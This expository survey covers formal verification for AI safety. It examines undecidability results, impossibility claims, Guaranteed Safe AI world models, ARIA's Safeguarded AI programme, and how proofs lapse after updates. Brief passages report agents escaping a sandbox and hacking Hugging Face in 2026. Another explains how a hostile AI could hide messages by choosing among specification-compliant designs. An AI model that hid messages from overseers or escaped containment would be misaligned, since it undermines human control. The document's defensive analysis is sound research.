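An AI system that looks for exploits proposes inputs and tests each one. Kang and Kim prove that, whatever computable method proposes the inputs and whatever computable rule determines when to give up, the search will report "no exploit found" for infinitely many unsafe programs. A failed search therefore does not, in general, show that no exploit exists, even if the system has learned from every exploit ever written.

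Any search for exploits that always stops with an answer must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, someone could list those programs in a table with the correct answers and consult the table before each search. The combination would classify every program correctly, which is impossible because the halting problem is undecidable. The argument doesn't depend on how the search chooses its inputs, so it applies equally to the best model and to a program that tries all inputs in numerical order. A search that stops only when it finds an exploit will find one if it exists, provided it eventually tries every input, but it will run forever on a safe program.

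Despite the theorem, a failed search for exploits is still some evidence that none exist. The theorem doesn't establish how common the misjudged programs are, and a better search finds more of the existing exploits within the same budget. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs built to defeat the checker, and found that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". This result is somewhat reassuring about accidental faults, but much less so about attackers, who look for the cases a search has missed.

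A failed search also does more harm in security than in mathematics. Mathematicians lose only computing time when a model finds no proof of a conjecture, but an operator may go on relying on a sandbox when a model finds no exploit in it, as OpenAI did before the escape in July 2026.

Kang and Kim therefore advise developers to design a system that contains an agent so that they can prove it safe before deployment, rather than building it first and looking for a proof afterwards. A proof, like an exploit, is finite and anyone can check it. The search for a proof may fail, because unsafe programs have no valid safety proof and some safe programs have none in the chosen theory. But a developer who hasn't deployed the system yet can discard a design they can't prove safe and choose another.

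### Secrets, deadlines and incomplete rulebooks

Pérez-Acle extends the comparison to requirements that are not safety properties. A gatekeeper has two finite rulebooks, one for allowing programs and one for refusing them, and must base every decision on evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

| Requirement | Can a rulebook cover every violation? | Can a rulebook cover every compliant program? |
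|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secret memos the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |
| Any of these, judged on the first $T$ steps only | Yes | Yes, but checking can take almost $T$ steps |

An observer can be unable to confirm a leak because the two reports may differ only in length. If one report has stopped growing, the observer can't tell whether it has ended or the program is just slow. The observer also can't tell whether a customer will never get an answer or will just have to wait a long time.

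Each question becomes decidable if programs are limited to $T$ steps, because the gatekeeper can run the program for that long. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. If one were, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and uses the remaining time to do the opposite of what the checker predicted. A similar construction shows that any correct rulebook of $n$ bits leaves out a compliant program of about $n$ bits.

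However, a gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program. Pérez-Acle shows that it needs only a checkable set that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. These are the same two bounds as $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ for the payment agent. The gatekeeper may refuse safe programs that fall between these bounds, which makes it less useful but causes no harm.

### Particular programs and finite machines

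Undecidability applies to infinite collections of questions. Any single program is either safe or unsafe, and there may be a proof of which it is.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, the machines of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. When they wrote, nobody knew whether about 40 five-state machines would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the question for every five-state machine, with a proof checked in Rocq. Those that stop do so within 47,176,870 steps. This does not make the halting problem decidable, because a method that works for five states need not work for six.

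Real computers, unlike Turing's machines, also have finite memory. A computer with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states, so in principle one could prove it safe by checking every state it can reach. But a single kilobyte has about $10^{2466}$ possible states. Kang and Kim therefore argue that finiteness helps the defender very little in practice, since tests can reach only a tiny fraction of the states. An invariant covers all the states without requiring a check of each one.

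### Building from provable parts

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) concludes from Rice's theorem that developers should start with components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. Every system built this way has the property. There are infinitely many such systems, and developers don't need the method to classify systems built in other ways.

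Halting is one property that suits this approach. Each layer of an ordinary feed-forward network performs a fixed number of operations, so any finite stack of layers finishes. If the network's inputs have $L$ bits, someone could in principle test all $2^L$ of them. This is usually impractical, so Melo and colleagues suggest a filter that works like the gates described earlier. It checks each output and replaces a rejected one with a fixed reply that passes the same check.

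An agent that calls a model repeatedly can break this guarantee. Each call may finish while the loop that makes them runs forever, and a judge that examines one output at a time may miss harm that develops over several. The simplest remedy that Melo and colleagues propose is a counter that stops the whole system after a set number of steps. They also propose a utility function, a score for the system to maximise, that falls as time passes. This gives a weaker guarantee than the counter, because the system stops only if it actually maximises the score.

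Guaranteed halting alone does not make a system's other properties decidable, contrary to what Melo and colleagues say. For example, suppose a program takes a number $n$, runs a machine $T$ for $n$ steps, does harm if $T$ has stopped by then, and otherwise exits. The program halts for every $n$, but it is safe for every $n$ exactly when $T$ never halts, which no method can decide for every $T$. The claim does hold if the inputs are also bounded, as they are for a network with $L$ input bits.

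### The consistency regress

Even a valid proof that a program is safe depends on the assumption that the theory it is written in is consistent. Suppose a theory $T$ that includes basic arithmetic proves that $P$ is safe, but $P$ is not. Then some input leads to a violation after a finite number of steps. Since $T$ can prove the result of any finite calculation, it also proves that $P$ is unsafe, which makes $T$ inconsistent. So if $T$ is consistent and proves that $P$ is safe, the formal model of $P$ is safe.

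Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which also limited the proof about Lean's con-leche kernel, shows that a consistent $T$ cannot prove its own consistency. A stronger theory may prove that $T$ is consistent, but then the stronger theory's consistency is in question, and so on without end.

Kang and Kim consider the assumption worth making. Proofs replace a separate unproved claim of safety for each new program with one unproved claim shared by all of them, that a theory mathematicians have examined for about a century is consistent. The regress does not settle more practical questions, such as whether the specification is right and whether the model matches the deployed system.

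### Hasan's theorem about complex behaviour

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a limit on verifying individual decisions, not only whole programs. Hasan encodes an input, an output and a policy as one string of bits, $x$, and writes $P(x)$ if the output complies with the policy. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a string of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million.

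Hasan proves that for any sound theory whose proofs a program can list, there is a threshold above which the theory proves no statement of the form

$$P(x) \wedge K(x) > n .$$

Suppose a theory proved such a statement for $n = 1{,}000{,}000$. A program could search the theory's proofs in order until it found a proof of such a statement, then print the $x$ in it. The program needs only a proof checker for the theory and the number $n$, which might take 100,000 bits in all. So a 100,000-bit program would print a string that supposedly has no program of a million bits or fewer, which is a contradiction.

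The theorem is correct, but its proof doesn't depend on the policy. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a theory can't prove $K(x) > n$ for large $n$, so it can't prove $K(x) > n$ and $P(x)$ together either. This doesn't rule out a proof of $P(x)$ alone.

Hasan nevertheless states as a corollary that no such theory can certify every compliant case whose complexity exceeds a given bound. This does not follow. Suppose $x$ complies with a policy exactly when its first bit is 0. Half of all strings of each length comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful, and most of them are highly complex. Yet a verifier can prove that any of them complies by reading its first bit.

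If a program can always decide whether a case complies, a theory with basic arithmetic can prove compliance in every case that complies by following the program's calculation. Hasan's examples include a minimum stopping distance, which a program can check from the recorded positions and speeds. If compliance is undecidable, some compliant cases may have no proof, but that would be because the policy is undecidable, which Hasan's theorem does not establish. Hasan sensibly recommends that systems attach a proof of compliance to each decision, but if the corollary were true, some compliant decisions would have no such proof in the chosen theory.

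### Questions about the system's own answer

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the same time. The result depends on their definitions. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving each problem that a human can provably solve.

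Suppose a system $A$ is used to determine whether programs always stop, and that it always gives an answer and doesn't use randomness. We can construct a program that runs $A$ on the program's own text. If $A$ answers "always stops", the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops at once. A safe system can't answer "always stops", because the program would then loop forever and the answer would be false. So if $A$ is safe, the program does stop. Anyone who assumes that $A$ is safe can prove this, but $A$ can't give the correct answer.

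The person has an advantage here only because the program contains $A$. A second AI system that assumed $A$ was safe could also give the correct answer. A person would be equally unable to answer correctly about a program that waited for their verdict and then did the opposite. Under the definition of AGI, a single unanswered question of this kind disqualifies a system that can solve every other problem, even though answering "don't know" does no harm.

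Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case. Extending $A$ to handle the problem program doesn't help, because they can build a new problem program for the extended system. They also prove a version with a time limit, in which people can show in a few lines that a program won't stop within $T$ steps, but $A$ can't establish this unless it runs for almost $T$ steps. In another version, $A$ may give probabilities that are off by up to 0.25, but it still has to abstain on some program that stops at least 99% of the time.

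Such problems could arise in practice if a general-purpose system had to verify software that calls the same system. But "safe" in this theorem means truthful, so a system that gives accurate instructions for a weapon counts as safe. The theorem therefore has little bearing on whether proofs can prevent harm.

### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that only a narrow AI that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting safety certificate. The paper treats a safety property $P$ as a set of acceptable functions and an update rule $\Phi$ as a program that turns one version of a system into the next. Its central theorem is that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every version $x$ whether $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ both satisfy $P$ or both fail to, as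 opposed to only one of them satisfying it.

From this, Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if $x$ is known to be safe, no algorithm can determine whether $\Phi(x)$ will be. The paper's example contradicts this. There, a version counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the update removes the answers for every input except 0, so the updated version is never safe. Given a safe $x$, an algorithm that always answers "the update breaks it" is therefore always right. The original question is undecidable only because no algorithm can tell, for every $x$, whether it was safe to begin with.

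Even when the old version of a program is known to be acceptable, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the updated version is too. Suppose a program is acceptable if it answers every input, and the update reads the old version's answer to input 0 as the number of a machine. On input $n$, the new version runs that machine for $n$ steps, then loops forever if the machine has stopped and answers 0 if it hasn't. The new version is acceptable exactly when the machine never stops, so an algorithm that could always decide whether it is acceptable would solve the halting problem.

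But designers can choose an update rule that requires each new version to come with a proof that it satisfies $P$, and keeps the old version running until a checker accepts the proof. If the first version satisfies $P$ and no update can alter the checker, every later version satisfies it too, by induction. The system can keep changing its behaviour indefinitely, though it must forgo safe updates for which it finds no proof. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such a scheme and correctly objects that it offers no general guarantee of successful recertification, but a failed recertification leaves the old version in place. Gumbau Mezquita also concedes that the paper's theorem may not apply if the system can make only certain permitted changes.

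Two further arguments in the paper are narrower than they seem. The first shows that any verifier can be fooled if it only observes a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs. Dijkstra made the same point about testing, and it does not apply to a proof based on the program's code. The second is that a supervisor of an AGI must itself be an AGI, which then needs its own supervisor, and so on. But in proof-carrying code, a small checker can verify a proof no matter how capable the system that produced it is.

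Gumbau Mezquita also objects to the finite machines of Melo and colleagues, citing Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether the sentence holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita infers that nobody can certify safety across all possible finite hardware. But the theorem only rules out an algorithm that works for every sentence. A particular sentence can still have a proof that covers every finite structure, just as the induction for the payment gate covers any number of proposals.

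### Other impossibility claims

Several other papers draw similar conclusions from general theorems. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Gödel's and Turing's results that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. Even so, a gate can still enforce a limit on an AI's actions when nobody can predict them. The more careful *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that checking alignment over all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for architectures that can express any computation, but adds that some restricted systems may still be easy to verify.

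Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, offers five mathematical arguments that safe and highly capable AI is out of reach. One is that safe policies have measure zero, so a policy chosen at random would almost never be safe. But developers don't choose policies at random. The pairs of numbers $(a, b)$ with $a = b$ also have measure zero among all pairs, yet a program that copies $a$ into $b$ produces only such pairs. Another argument is that verifying a policy is coNP-complete, but this result concerns the hardest cases, as does the NP-completeness result for ReLU networks.

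Yao also argues that machine learning can't be made safe because developers use it when they can't list all the rules, while teaching safety would require examples drawn from a complete list. This is a serious objection to relying on training alone, but a weaker one to using a gate, which can enforce the rules people can write down even if the list is incomplete.

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that such a list will always be incomplete for a concept like harm. Young treats the true concept as a random variable $O$ and the AI's specification as another, $I$, and states that whenever the concept is ambiguous,

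$$I(O; I) < H(O) .$$

The left side measures how much the specification reveals about the concept, and the right side measures how much there is to know about it. Ambiguity alone does not imply the inequality, because a specification that always matched the concept would make the two sides equal. The result therefore assumes that no specification can match the concept exactly. This assumption is plausible for harm, but it is most of what Young set out to prove.

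Young proposes limiting what a machine can physically do, such as its speed, force and reach, with hardware that works independently of the software. A circuit breaker cuts the power when the current gets too high, whatever the program is doing, and engineers can verify this without having to define harm.

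## Writing the specification and modelling the world

Most proofs about software need no definition of harm because they concern only things a computer can observe, such as the payments a gate sends or the memory a program reads. But people mostly care about effects outside the computer, such as whether anyone falls ill. To prove something about those effects, someone has to describe the relevant part of the world mathematically and define which outcomes are acceptable. Several prominent researchers think this can be done, and that advanced AI makes it necessary.

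### The case for provable safety

In *Provably safe systems*, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro point out that no amount of intelligence lets anyone prove a false theorem, so even a superintelligent AI cannot make a machine do something the machine provably cannot do. They would let untrusted AI design software, hardware and plans, but would require a proof with each design and never let the AI write the proof checker. People would keep control of the specifications, with AI helping to make them complete.

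Tegmark and Omohundro extend their proposal to physical machines. A "provable contract" is a rule that secure hardware enforces by checking for compliance before a machine acts. To stop a terrorist group from using AI to create and release a virus, they propose a check at every stage. Design software would produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans", and neither DNA synthesizers nor drones would operate without a proof of safety. They compare this to the approval of new medicines, except that hardware would enforce the rules automatically.

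Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that this is probably the only way to avoid an existential disaster. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any statement true in every mathematical structure that satisfies a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. From this theorem and the fact that computers have finitely many states, they infer that a safety property with no proof can be violated, and that a powerful AI may find a way to do it.

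If a finite computer is completely described, checking every state it can reach either finds a safety violation or amounts to a proof of safety, though the proof may be far too long for anyone to find. So if no proof exists, the computer is unsafe. This doesn't follow when the axioms leave something out. Suppose they describe a DNA synthesizer perfectly but don't settle whether a certain new protein is poisonous. Then the axioms are consistent with the protein being either poisonous or harmless, so neither can be proved. The lack of a safety proof is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the protein is dangerous.

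### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) generalises the idea. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A Guaranteed Safe AI system has three components. The world model predicts how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, the specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

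Without a world model, a specification can cover only inputs and outputs. "The machine makes no sequence on this list" is about outputs, but "nobody falls ill because of what the machine makes" is about outcomes. The guarantee can be a proof that a violation never happens, or an upper bound on its probability. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

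| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics, or a specification that holds in every possible world |
| Specification | Human judges' intuitions | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
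| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated searches for failures | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |

The payment agent's daily limit holds whatever happens in the outside world, because the theorem concerns only the payments that the gate sends. The proof therefore needs no world model, but for the same reason it can't rule out fraud.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model can allow a whole set of behaviours instead of predicting what a person will do. The verifier then has to prove the property for every behaviour in the set. For example, a model for a self-driving car might let a pedestrian move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. If the car needs four seconds to stop, it has to allow for the pedestrian moving up to 12 metres in any direction in that time. A larger set of behaviours makes the guarantee more reliable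 but the car less useful, and a large enough set would prevent the car from driving at all.

A guarantee can also take account of errors in the model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. If the verifier proves that the system meets its specification for $n$ steps, then in reality it does so with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

Over 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, but only 37% if $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand. The proof does not supply $\varepsilon$, so someone has to estimate it from experience. The guarantee therefore still depends partly on the kind of evidence that Dalrymple and colleagues consider insufficient on its own. An estimate from ordinary use is too optimistic if an attacker is looking for situations where the model is wrong.

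### The DNA synthesizer

A DNA synthesizer makes DNA with whatever sequence a customer orders. Dalrymple and colleagues list synthesizers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the easier tasks, which need no complex specification or world model. In contrast, another of their examples, an AI that verifies that the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence stays below a set limit, needs a world model that describes how molecular structure relates to disease.

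Engineers could achieve the first goal with existing methods. Let $L$ be a finite list of forbidden sequences. The specification is

$$\forall s:\; \text{made}(s) \Rightarrow \text{no member of } L \text{ occurs in } s .$$

The controller checks the order one position at a time and refuses the order if a forbidden sequence begins at that position. The invariant is that no forbidden sequence begins at any position checked so far. This is true before the first check, and each successful check extends it by one position. The controller starts the machine only after the invariant covers the whole order.

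The proof assumes that the hardware makes what the controller specifies and that orders have no other route to the machine. Engineers can investigate both assumptions. But the proof doesn't show that the sequences in $L$ are dangerous, and it would be equally valid if they were all harmless. The protection depends on the experts who write the list, and an unlisted dangerous sequence gets through. The company could also refuse anything similar to a listed sequence, by some exact measure of similarity. Compliance with that rule can also be proved, but the rule would block more legitimate orders.

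The second goal replaces the list with a predicate:

$$\forall s:\; \text{made}(s) \Rightarrow \text{harmless}(s) .$$

Someone has to define "harmless" and model what the DNA could do once it leaves the machine. The same sequence may be inert in a test tube and cause disease in a person, and its effect may depend on that person's immune system. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal asks for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists do not yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

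We are far from being able to simulate the effects directly. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign simulated 20 minutes of the life of a very simple cell containing about two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex, and a disease can take years to develop.

A simulation also needs data about its starting state. When scientists at Google helped map a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, the data took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes, and a map of its structure would still not show what each cell was doing. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. They propose to infer those facts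 from data and allow for uncertainty, but the relevant data may not exist for a new sequence.

Software has a similar problem. A programmer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, which is a property of the program itself. But to prove that the program never triggers a fault in anyone else's database server, the programmer would need a description of every server it might contact, including faults nobody has discovered.

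### Proofs without simulation

Supporters of broad guarantees reply that a proof about a physical system does not have to simulate it. Consider a weight of mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, where $x$ is its distance from the resting position and $v$ its speed. Its motion obeys $m\,\frac{dv}{dt} = -kx$, and its energy is

$$E = \tfrac12 m v^2 + \tfrac12 k x^2 .$$

The energy changes at the rate $v\left(m\frac{dv}{dt} + kx\right)$, which is zero. Since the first term of $E$ is never negative, the weight can never be further from its resting position than

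$$|x| \le \sqrt{2E/k} .$$

If $k$ is 200 newtons per metre and $E$ is 1 joule, the limit is 10 centimetres, however long the weight moves. The energy works like the invariant for Lamport's buffer. We don't need to calculate the path or know exactly where the weight started, because an upper limit on its initial energy is enough. Friction only lowers the energy, so the 10-centimetre limit still holds, but it fails if someone pushes the weight.

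Dalrymple makes the same point in a July 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. A world model might support a proof that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%, even though it won't predict the weather 15 years ahead. The proofs could be too complicated for anyone to understand, as long as people can check the scientific assumptions behind them. Dalrymple thinks thousands of scientists could audit those assumptions with help from AI.

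This reply works best for power grids, aircraft and other systems whose designers chose the parts and know the laws that govern them. It works much less well for the synthesizer, because nobody knows of a quantity we could calculate from a DNA sequence that limits the harm the DNA can do, as energy limits the movement of the weight.

Nobody can derive the behaviour of a human body from known physics, even if that physics covers nearly everything that happens on Earth, as supporters also argue. Engineers and doctors rely on approximations that come largely from measurements of materials and patients, and each approximation is reliable only under conditions like those in which people tested it.

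Dalrymple and colleagues offer another argument that good enough models must be possible. An AI that could threaten humanity would itself need to predict the world accurately to carry out complicated plans reliably. But the AI would only have to predict what happens under the plan it follows, while a safety proof has to cover every plan it could follow.

Proponents' best defence of world models is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them openly, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. Hatfield-Dodds objects that someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Both activities are useful for a DNA synthesizer that checks requests against a list of dangerous sequences. Experts decide which sequences are dangerous, and the proof ensures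 that the machine applies their decision every time. For harm in general, deciding what is dangerous is nearly all the work, and a formal proof adds little until experts have done it.

### Narrower and more cautious specifications

Some supporters complain that critics attack a more ambitious goal than the one they propose. This is partly fair, since the original proposal includes machines that refuse listed pathogens. But it also includes the broader goal of bounding the risk of any sequence, and Tegmark and Omohundro's demand for designs that are provably safe for humans is broader still. The biological objection still holds against both broader goals.

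Dalrymple's more recent plans avoid the need to model human biology. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple says verification would limit what a system can build, rather than check that a particular genetic code is not a virus. For example, a superintelligent AI might run a factory that produces protective masks, and the proof would show that the factory can make only masks. Such a proof requires a model of the factory. The masks would reduce the harm from a pandemic, though they would not stop anyone from starting one.

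A specification can also be deliberately stricter than necessary. Dalrymple and colleagues call a condition conservative if it is sufficient for safety but not necessary. For example, a synthesizer could accept only sequences from a list that biologists have studied thoroughly and consider harmless.

Conservative specifications also limit what follows from Young's inequality, $I(O;I) < H(O)$, by which no specification of harm is complete. Suppose a company receives eight equally likely orders, four of them harmful, and its gate accepts only two, both harmless. Let $O$ be whether an order is harmful and $I$ the gate's decision. Then $H(O)$ is 1 bit. Among the six refused orders, four are harmful, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty, so

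$$I(O;I) = 1 - \tfrac{6}{8} \times 0.92 \approx 0.31 .$$

The gate's decisions provide less than a third of the information about whether orders are harmful, yet it never accepts a harmful one. So even if Young is right that no specification can match harm exactly, a company can still guarantee against harm if it is willing to turn away some harmless orders. The company must still get the list of accepted sequences right, which requires evidence from biology.

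Specifying a proxy for harm that is easier to measure is riskier. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can track harm well in normal use and still fail once a capable AI optimises for it. If the specification limited hospital admissions, an AI could satisfy it by making hospitals harder to reach.

Sometimes a specification for a whole system is easier to write than one for its parts. No formula defines which camera images show a pedestrian, but engineers can define a collision exactly in terms of positions and speeds. To prove that a self-driving car avoids collisions, they still need an assumption about how often its cameras miss a pedestrian.

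A specification that leaves many options open creates another danger if the AI is hostile. If 1,024 mask designs all satisfy the specification, the AI can send a 10-bit message by choosing among them ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$). A complicated design leaves room for much longer messages, which could influence the people who read them. Dalrymple suggests adding perhaps fifty tiebreakers, such as the smoothest surface and the most even curvature, until only one design is best. The AI would have to prove that its answer is the only correct one, so it could only give that answer or refuse.

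Dalrymple's rough guess is that tasks with this sort of specification account for 5–12% of GDP. That figure covers what might eventually be possible, not what anyone can do today. Even if all of it were achieved, about nine-tenths of the economy would have no such guarantee.

### Cheap proofs and the remaining objections

The work of writing proofs used to be one of the strongest objections to formal verification, and in 2024 critics doubted that AI would reduce it much before becoming too powerful to control. AI agents have since written the proofs for a whole kernel in the xv6 project, which largely removes the objection for software.

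AI can also propose specifications, criticise them and look for cases where two versions disagree. But proofs cannot establish what an unfamiliar protein does in the body. That requires experiments, some of which take years. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a UK research programme on these methods, Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

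Better engineering theory has made bridges much safer, though some still fail. Dalrymple and colleagues cite figures that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with a later failure rate of less than 0.4% per decade. Supporters of formal verification want to write engineering rules of this kind in Lean, so that an AI's bridge design would come with a proof that it follows them. Customers could check the proof without trusting the designer.

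Such a proof would catch honest mistakes. But bridge rules work partly because the engineers who use them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could look for a design that obeys every rule but fails in a way none of them covers. Supporters agree that current engineering rules would not withstand a powerful AI and want much stricter ones, but nobody has written these for most fields yet.

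A model can also omit something important by accident. In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a tested environment behaved in a way that its designers' model did not include. OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Even with a perfect model, a buyer needs to know that the proof applies to the machine they received. A proof about a synthesizer's design does not show that the synthesizer in the laboratory contains the same chips, or that nobody has added a second route for orders. The buyer has to rely on inspections or tamper-proof hardware for that. Dalrymple and colleagues expect proofs to help countries or companies that do not trust each other, but a proof about a physical machine can do so only if they also trust the inspection. Ammann lists the link between a proof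 and the actual system among the problems that still need research.

The final dispute is about which AI systems people would use. Tegmark and Omohundro expect powerful deployed systems to consist mostly of ordinary verified code. Neural networks would discover the algorithms, and other AI tools would translate them into code with little or no loss of performance. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doubts that it can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If it can't, companies will keep using neural networks for those tasks and will need other ways to make them safe. The available evidence favours Hatfield-Dodds, because proofs based on understanding a network's weights have so far covered only very small models.

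Hatfield-Dodds also thinks it would be hard to keep AI as a mere tool. A user can turn it into an agent with a short loop of code that asks the tool which action to take and passes the answer to a robot. A gate on the robot could still limit what it does, but only by rules that someone has managed to write.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check other systems' actions against a world model and a specification, and to show that it worked in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped this would help persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

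| Part of the programme | Original plan | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs | Larger budget and wider scope, now including software and hardware verification |
| Machine learning | £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the AI | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
| Applications | Physical systems such as energy networks and supply chains | Mainly cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight new projects |

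ARIA stopped the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme in November 2025. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. The programme no longer needed a team to develop abilities that commercial models would soon have, and it would probably have selected none of the applicants.

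ARIA also changed its plans for applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams that were to develop methods for quantitative safety guarantees. ARIA let the existing projects finish but dropped the planned second round for physical systems. On its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA explains that it had wanted to demonstrate a safer alternative to general-purpose chatbots, on the hypothesis that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available. It says rapid progress proved that hypothesis false.

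Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026 says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Dalrymple says in the interview that a worldwide agreement to use AI only in this way is still technically possible but no longer politically feasible. The tools would instead help well-behaved AI systems prove things to one another and cooperate against rogue ones.

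Cybersecurity suits formal methods better than biology does. The code is available, and engineers can describe the computer it runs on almost completely. In a programme by DARPA, the US defence research agency, verified software, including the seL4 kernel, withstood prolonged attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter that can carry a crew. ARIA's eight new projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

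The programme had produced mainly theory by July 2026. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, whose results are meant to go into one book-length definition of the languages for world models and proofs. Dalrymple expected it to be published in September. Programmers had also started work on Kolm, a database that checks proofs as many AI agents build them together, but Dalrymple said there was not yet a world-modelling tool to try.

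One of the original application teams, which studies pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of their processes. It is now working with companies to test its methods. Dalrymple expects useful tools for modelling supply chains, power grids and similar systems by the end of 2027, when the programme is due to finish.

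## How a guarantee can lapse while a system is in use

A proof about a deployed system is a conditional statement,

$$A \Rightarrow (S \text{ satisfies } P),$$

where $S$ is one exact system, $A$ is a list of assumptions about its surroundings and $P$ is the specification. The statement stays true forever, but it protects people only while $S$ is the system in use and $A$ describes the world around it. Someone may retrain the model, give the agent a new tool or drive the car onto ice. Nothing warns the operator when this happens, because the theorem itself is still valid.

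Freezing the system would keep the proof relevant but leave known faults unfixed. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) points out that operators must update models regularly as inputs shift, new weaknesses are found and regulations change. Evaluating everything again is often too slow or expensive. How much operators need to re-evaluate depends on what changed and what was proved.

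| What changes | Does the old proof still apply? | What can be reused |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or fine-tuning | Not if it concerns the network. A proof about a gate still applies if it allows for any output | Parts of the verifier's search, or the whole guarantee if the new weights lie in a certified region |
| Quantization (storing the weights less precisely) | Not if it concerns the network | Parts of the verifier's search |
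| New tools or permissions | Only if it covers the new actions and they pass through the gate | Proofs about the existing actions |
| An input outside the verified set | No | Usually little |
| Altered surroundings | Only if its assumptions are still true | The whole proof, if the assumptions allowed for the new conditions |
| Removal of safeguards from an open-weight model | Not if it concerns a filter or gate. A bound on the unmodified weights still applies | The bound, which a new user can recompute |

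The proof in *Containment Verification* covers every action in the agent's interface, so adding a tool with a new type of action creates cases the proof does not cover. Rerunning the proof takes only seconds, but someone must also decide what the tool may do, which takes longer, and confirm that its effects pass through the gate.

Changing the rules in the middle of a task can also invalidate a guarantee. Suppose the payment agent has spent 80 dollars by noon, when the company lowers the daily limit from 100 to 50. The induction for the new limit has to start from a total of at most 50, so it fails because the total is already 80. If the update also resets the running total to zero, the agent can spend another 50 dollars and reach 130 for the day, more than either limit allows. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* requires a new version to start from a state compatible with its rules and to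 respect earlier commitments. Here the company could wait to lower the limit until midnight, when the daily total resets anyway.

Open-weight models are the hardest case, because users can remove any filter around the model. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that developers publish BEAVER's bounds with the weights, so that adopters can recompute them for the prompts they expect. But fine-tuning produces a different model, which the published bounds don't cover. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning quickly weakened safeguards, even when users meant no harm.

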